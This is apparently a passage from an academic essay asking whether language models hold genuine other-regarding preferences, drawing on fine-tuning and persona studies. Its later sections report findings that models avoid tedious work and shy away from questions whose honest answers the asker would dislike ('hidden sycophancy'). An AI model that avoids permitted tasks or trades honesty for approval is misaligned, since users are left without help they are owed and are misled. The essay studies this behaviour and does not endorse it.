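Training can install a utility function more accurately when the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B towards risk parameters of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 from the models' choices between new portfolios. These portfolios had the same format as the training ones, whereas Lu and colleagues tested their models in different games.

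### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues describe a model's replies as coming from a character called the Assistant. On their account, generosity in those replies belongs to the Assistant, just as Scrooge's meanness belongs to Scrooge rather than Dickens.

Assigned characters seem to override most of whatever the default character prefers. In Abels and colleagues' games, characters meant to be selfish put almost no weight on the partner's payoff. If the network had a strong concern for others that every character shared, these characters should have put more weight on it.

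We can learn what an actor cares about by watching them off stage. A network has no obvious offstage behavior, because every reply comes from some character, even if only the default one. The best evidence that the network itself has a preference would be a preference that all its characters share. A researcher could assign the model many roles, including some that give it no reason to care about the recipient's gain, then vary that gain and check whether some response to it is common to all the roles.

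Lu and colleagues also used prompts to assign GPT-4o a role, either as self-interested or as balancing self-interest with Kant's principle. It cooperated at high rates in both roles, and its choices did not respond to the payoffs as either role required. Fine-tuning changed its behaviour much more. A defender of the role view could reply that fine-tuning replaced the default character with a new one. This would explain why the trained models departed from their formulas in ways that suit familiar characters, such as a self-interested person who looks after their own family.

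Wang and colleagues accept that models largely behave like the persona they imitate, but in their experiments the models avoided tedious tasks, which a helpful assistant should not do. This is a problem for the role view. One possible answer is that the Assistant is partly based on people in the training texts, who also dislike sorting long lists of words.

It is also unclear what the character is doing when it answers. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced such replies, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative. He asks whether language models also perform intentional actions, and if so, which actions and from which desires. A model that answers "50" may be trying to give the user a good reply, with no aim concerning the other player. To test this, a researcher could write a prompt in which the user calls generous splits silly but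 doesn't ask for a smaller gift. A sharp drop in the gift would suggest that it depended more on what the user would like than on what the recipient would get.

### When a norm is itself a preference

Economists readily put norms into utility functions, as Krupka and Weber did, and Lu and colleagues call their Kantian rule a preference. On this view, a model trained to split equally prefers the act of splitting equally. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly think an agent's desires could motivate it to act out of duty, without any pleasure. If so, norms no longer seem distinct from preferences.

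Accepting all of this leaves open what the preference is about. Some choosers respond to the kind of act they are performing, and others respond to what happens to the recipient. Both can have utility functions, but only the second kind has a preference that fits the definition of other-regarding.

Lu and colleagues' moral function shows the difference. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players gets 100 tokens to divide, and each token given becomes m points for the recipient. If both players would give g tokens, each gets 100 − g points as the giver and mg points as the recipient. Under the moral function, each extra token given changes the player's score by ½(κm − 1). With κ = 0.5, the player gives everything when m is above 2 and nothing when it is below 2. A player who maximises their own payoff plus half the recipient's payoff makes the same choices.

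If the coin toss is removed and the player is told they will always be the giver, a player who values the recipient's payoff behaves as before. A player who follows the moral formula literally now gives nothing at any m, because they no longer receive any tokens when everyone gives. (A thoughtful Kantian would still imagine having been the recipient, but this reintroduces the coin toss.) This player's earlier choices looked like concern for the recipient, but they depended on what the player would get if everyone used the same rule.

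GPT-4o's behaviour before fine-tuning illustrates how following a rule can look like concern for others. When it moved second in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it returned cooperation 90 to 100 per cent of the time in all six versions of the game. People did so 15 to 50 per cent of the time, and generally more often when mutual cooperation had a higher payoff. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model followed a fixed rule such as "cooperate when possible". But in the fitted utility function, its estimated dislike of being ahead was 0.61, more than twice the estimate for people.

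We can test whether a text predictor responds to an act's effects or only to the act's description, even if it only ever encounters consequences as descriptions. People often learn about consequences from words too, for example when they give money after reading a charity's letter. The test is whether the model's decisions follow the consequence when the description changes. A prompt could leave out the recipient's payoff, so that the model has to work it out from a multiplier, a fee and a starting balance. If the model's gifts followed the result across many such prompts, they would depend on a quantity that none of the prompts stated.

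### Preferences that come from training

People learn their preferences. Parents praise children for sharing, and we don't conclude that a generous adult is pretending. Yet people commonly doubt a model's preferences because its developers put them there. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, since both keep what works. Mutations are random, while training adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference affects whether the resulting internal states have a function.

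The comparison with people is weaker in one respect when it comes to giving. A child who shares a toy sees how the other child reacts, but Lu and colleagues' models had no partner during training. Training adjusted their parameters until they reproduced a written answer, and nobody received any points. Human raters also usually judge a reply without seeing how it affects anyone else. Training of this kind could easily produce rules about what to write, so there is good reason to test for a norm before concluding that a model cares about recipients, but not to reject a preference that has passed those tests.

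Knowing where a disposition came from doesn't reliably tell us what it is, either. Lu and colleagues knew which formula had generated every training example, but the model they trained to be selfish still returned money to investors.

A preference can be real even if fine-tuning on 400 examples can replace it. An other-regarding preference has to be stable across prompts and settings, but it need not survive retraining, which changes the chooser itself. Buchanan and Foster draw a related distinction between instructions, which affect behaviour only while they are in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which changes the parameters that produce every reply.

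Wang and colleagues argue that developers' training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found. Customers will pay for tedious work, so developers have no reason to train models to avoid it. Many of the models preferred abstract questions to computer problems despite intensive training in programming. Wang and colleagues also found no obvious reason in training for the dislike of real estate tasks. They call such preferences "emergent" and compare them to the private preferences of individual people.

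A preference can come from training even if nobody intended it, as the dislike of dull work may have. These examples would be the best candidates for genuine preferences if a preference had to be unintended to be genuine, but none of them concerns another party's payoff.

In Wang and colleagues' data, the preference closest to regard for others is the models' avoidance of questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise identical question without it about 86 per cent of the time. They call this hidden sycophancy, because the models avoided these questions even when an answer would help. The choice depends on the asker, but it seems to depend more on how they would react to the reply than on whether the reply would help them.
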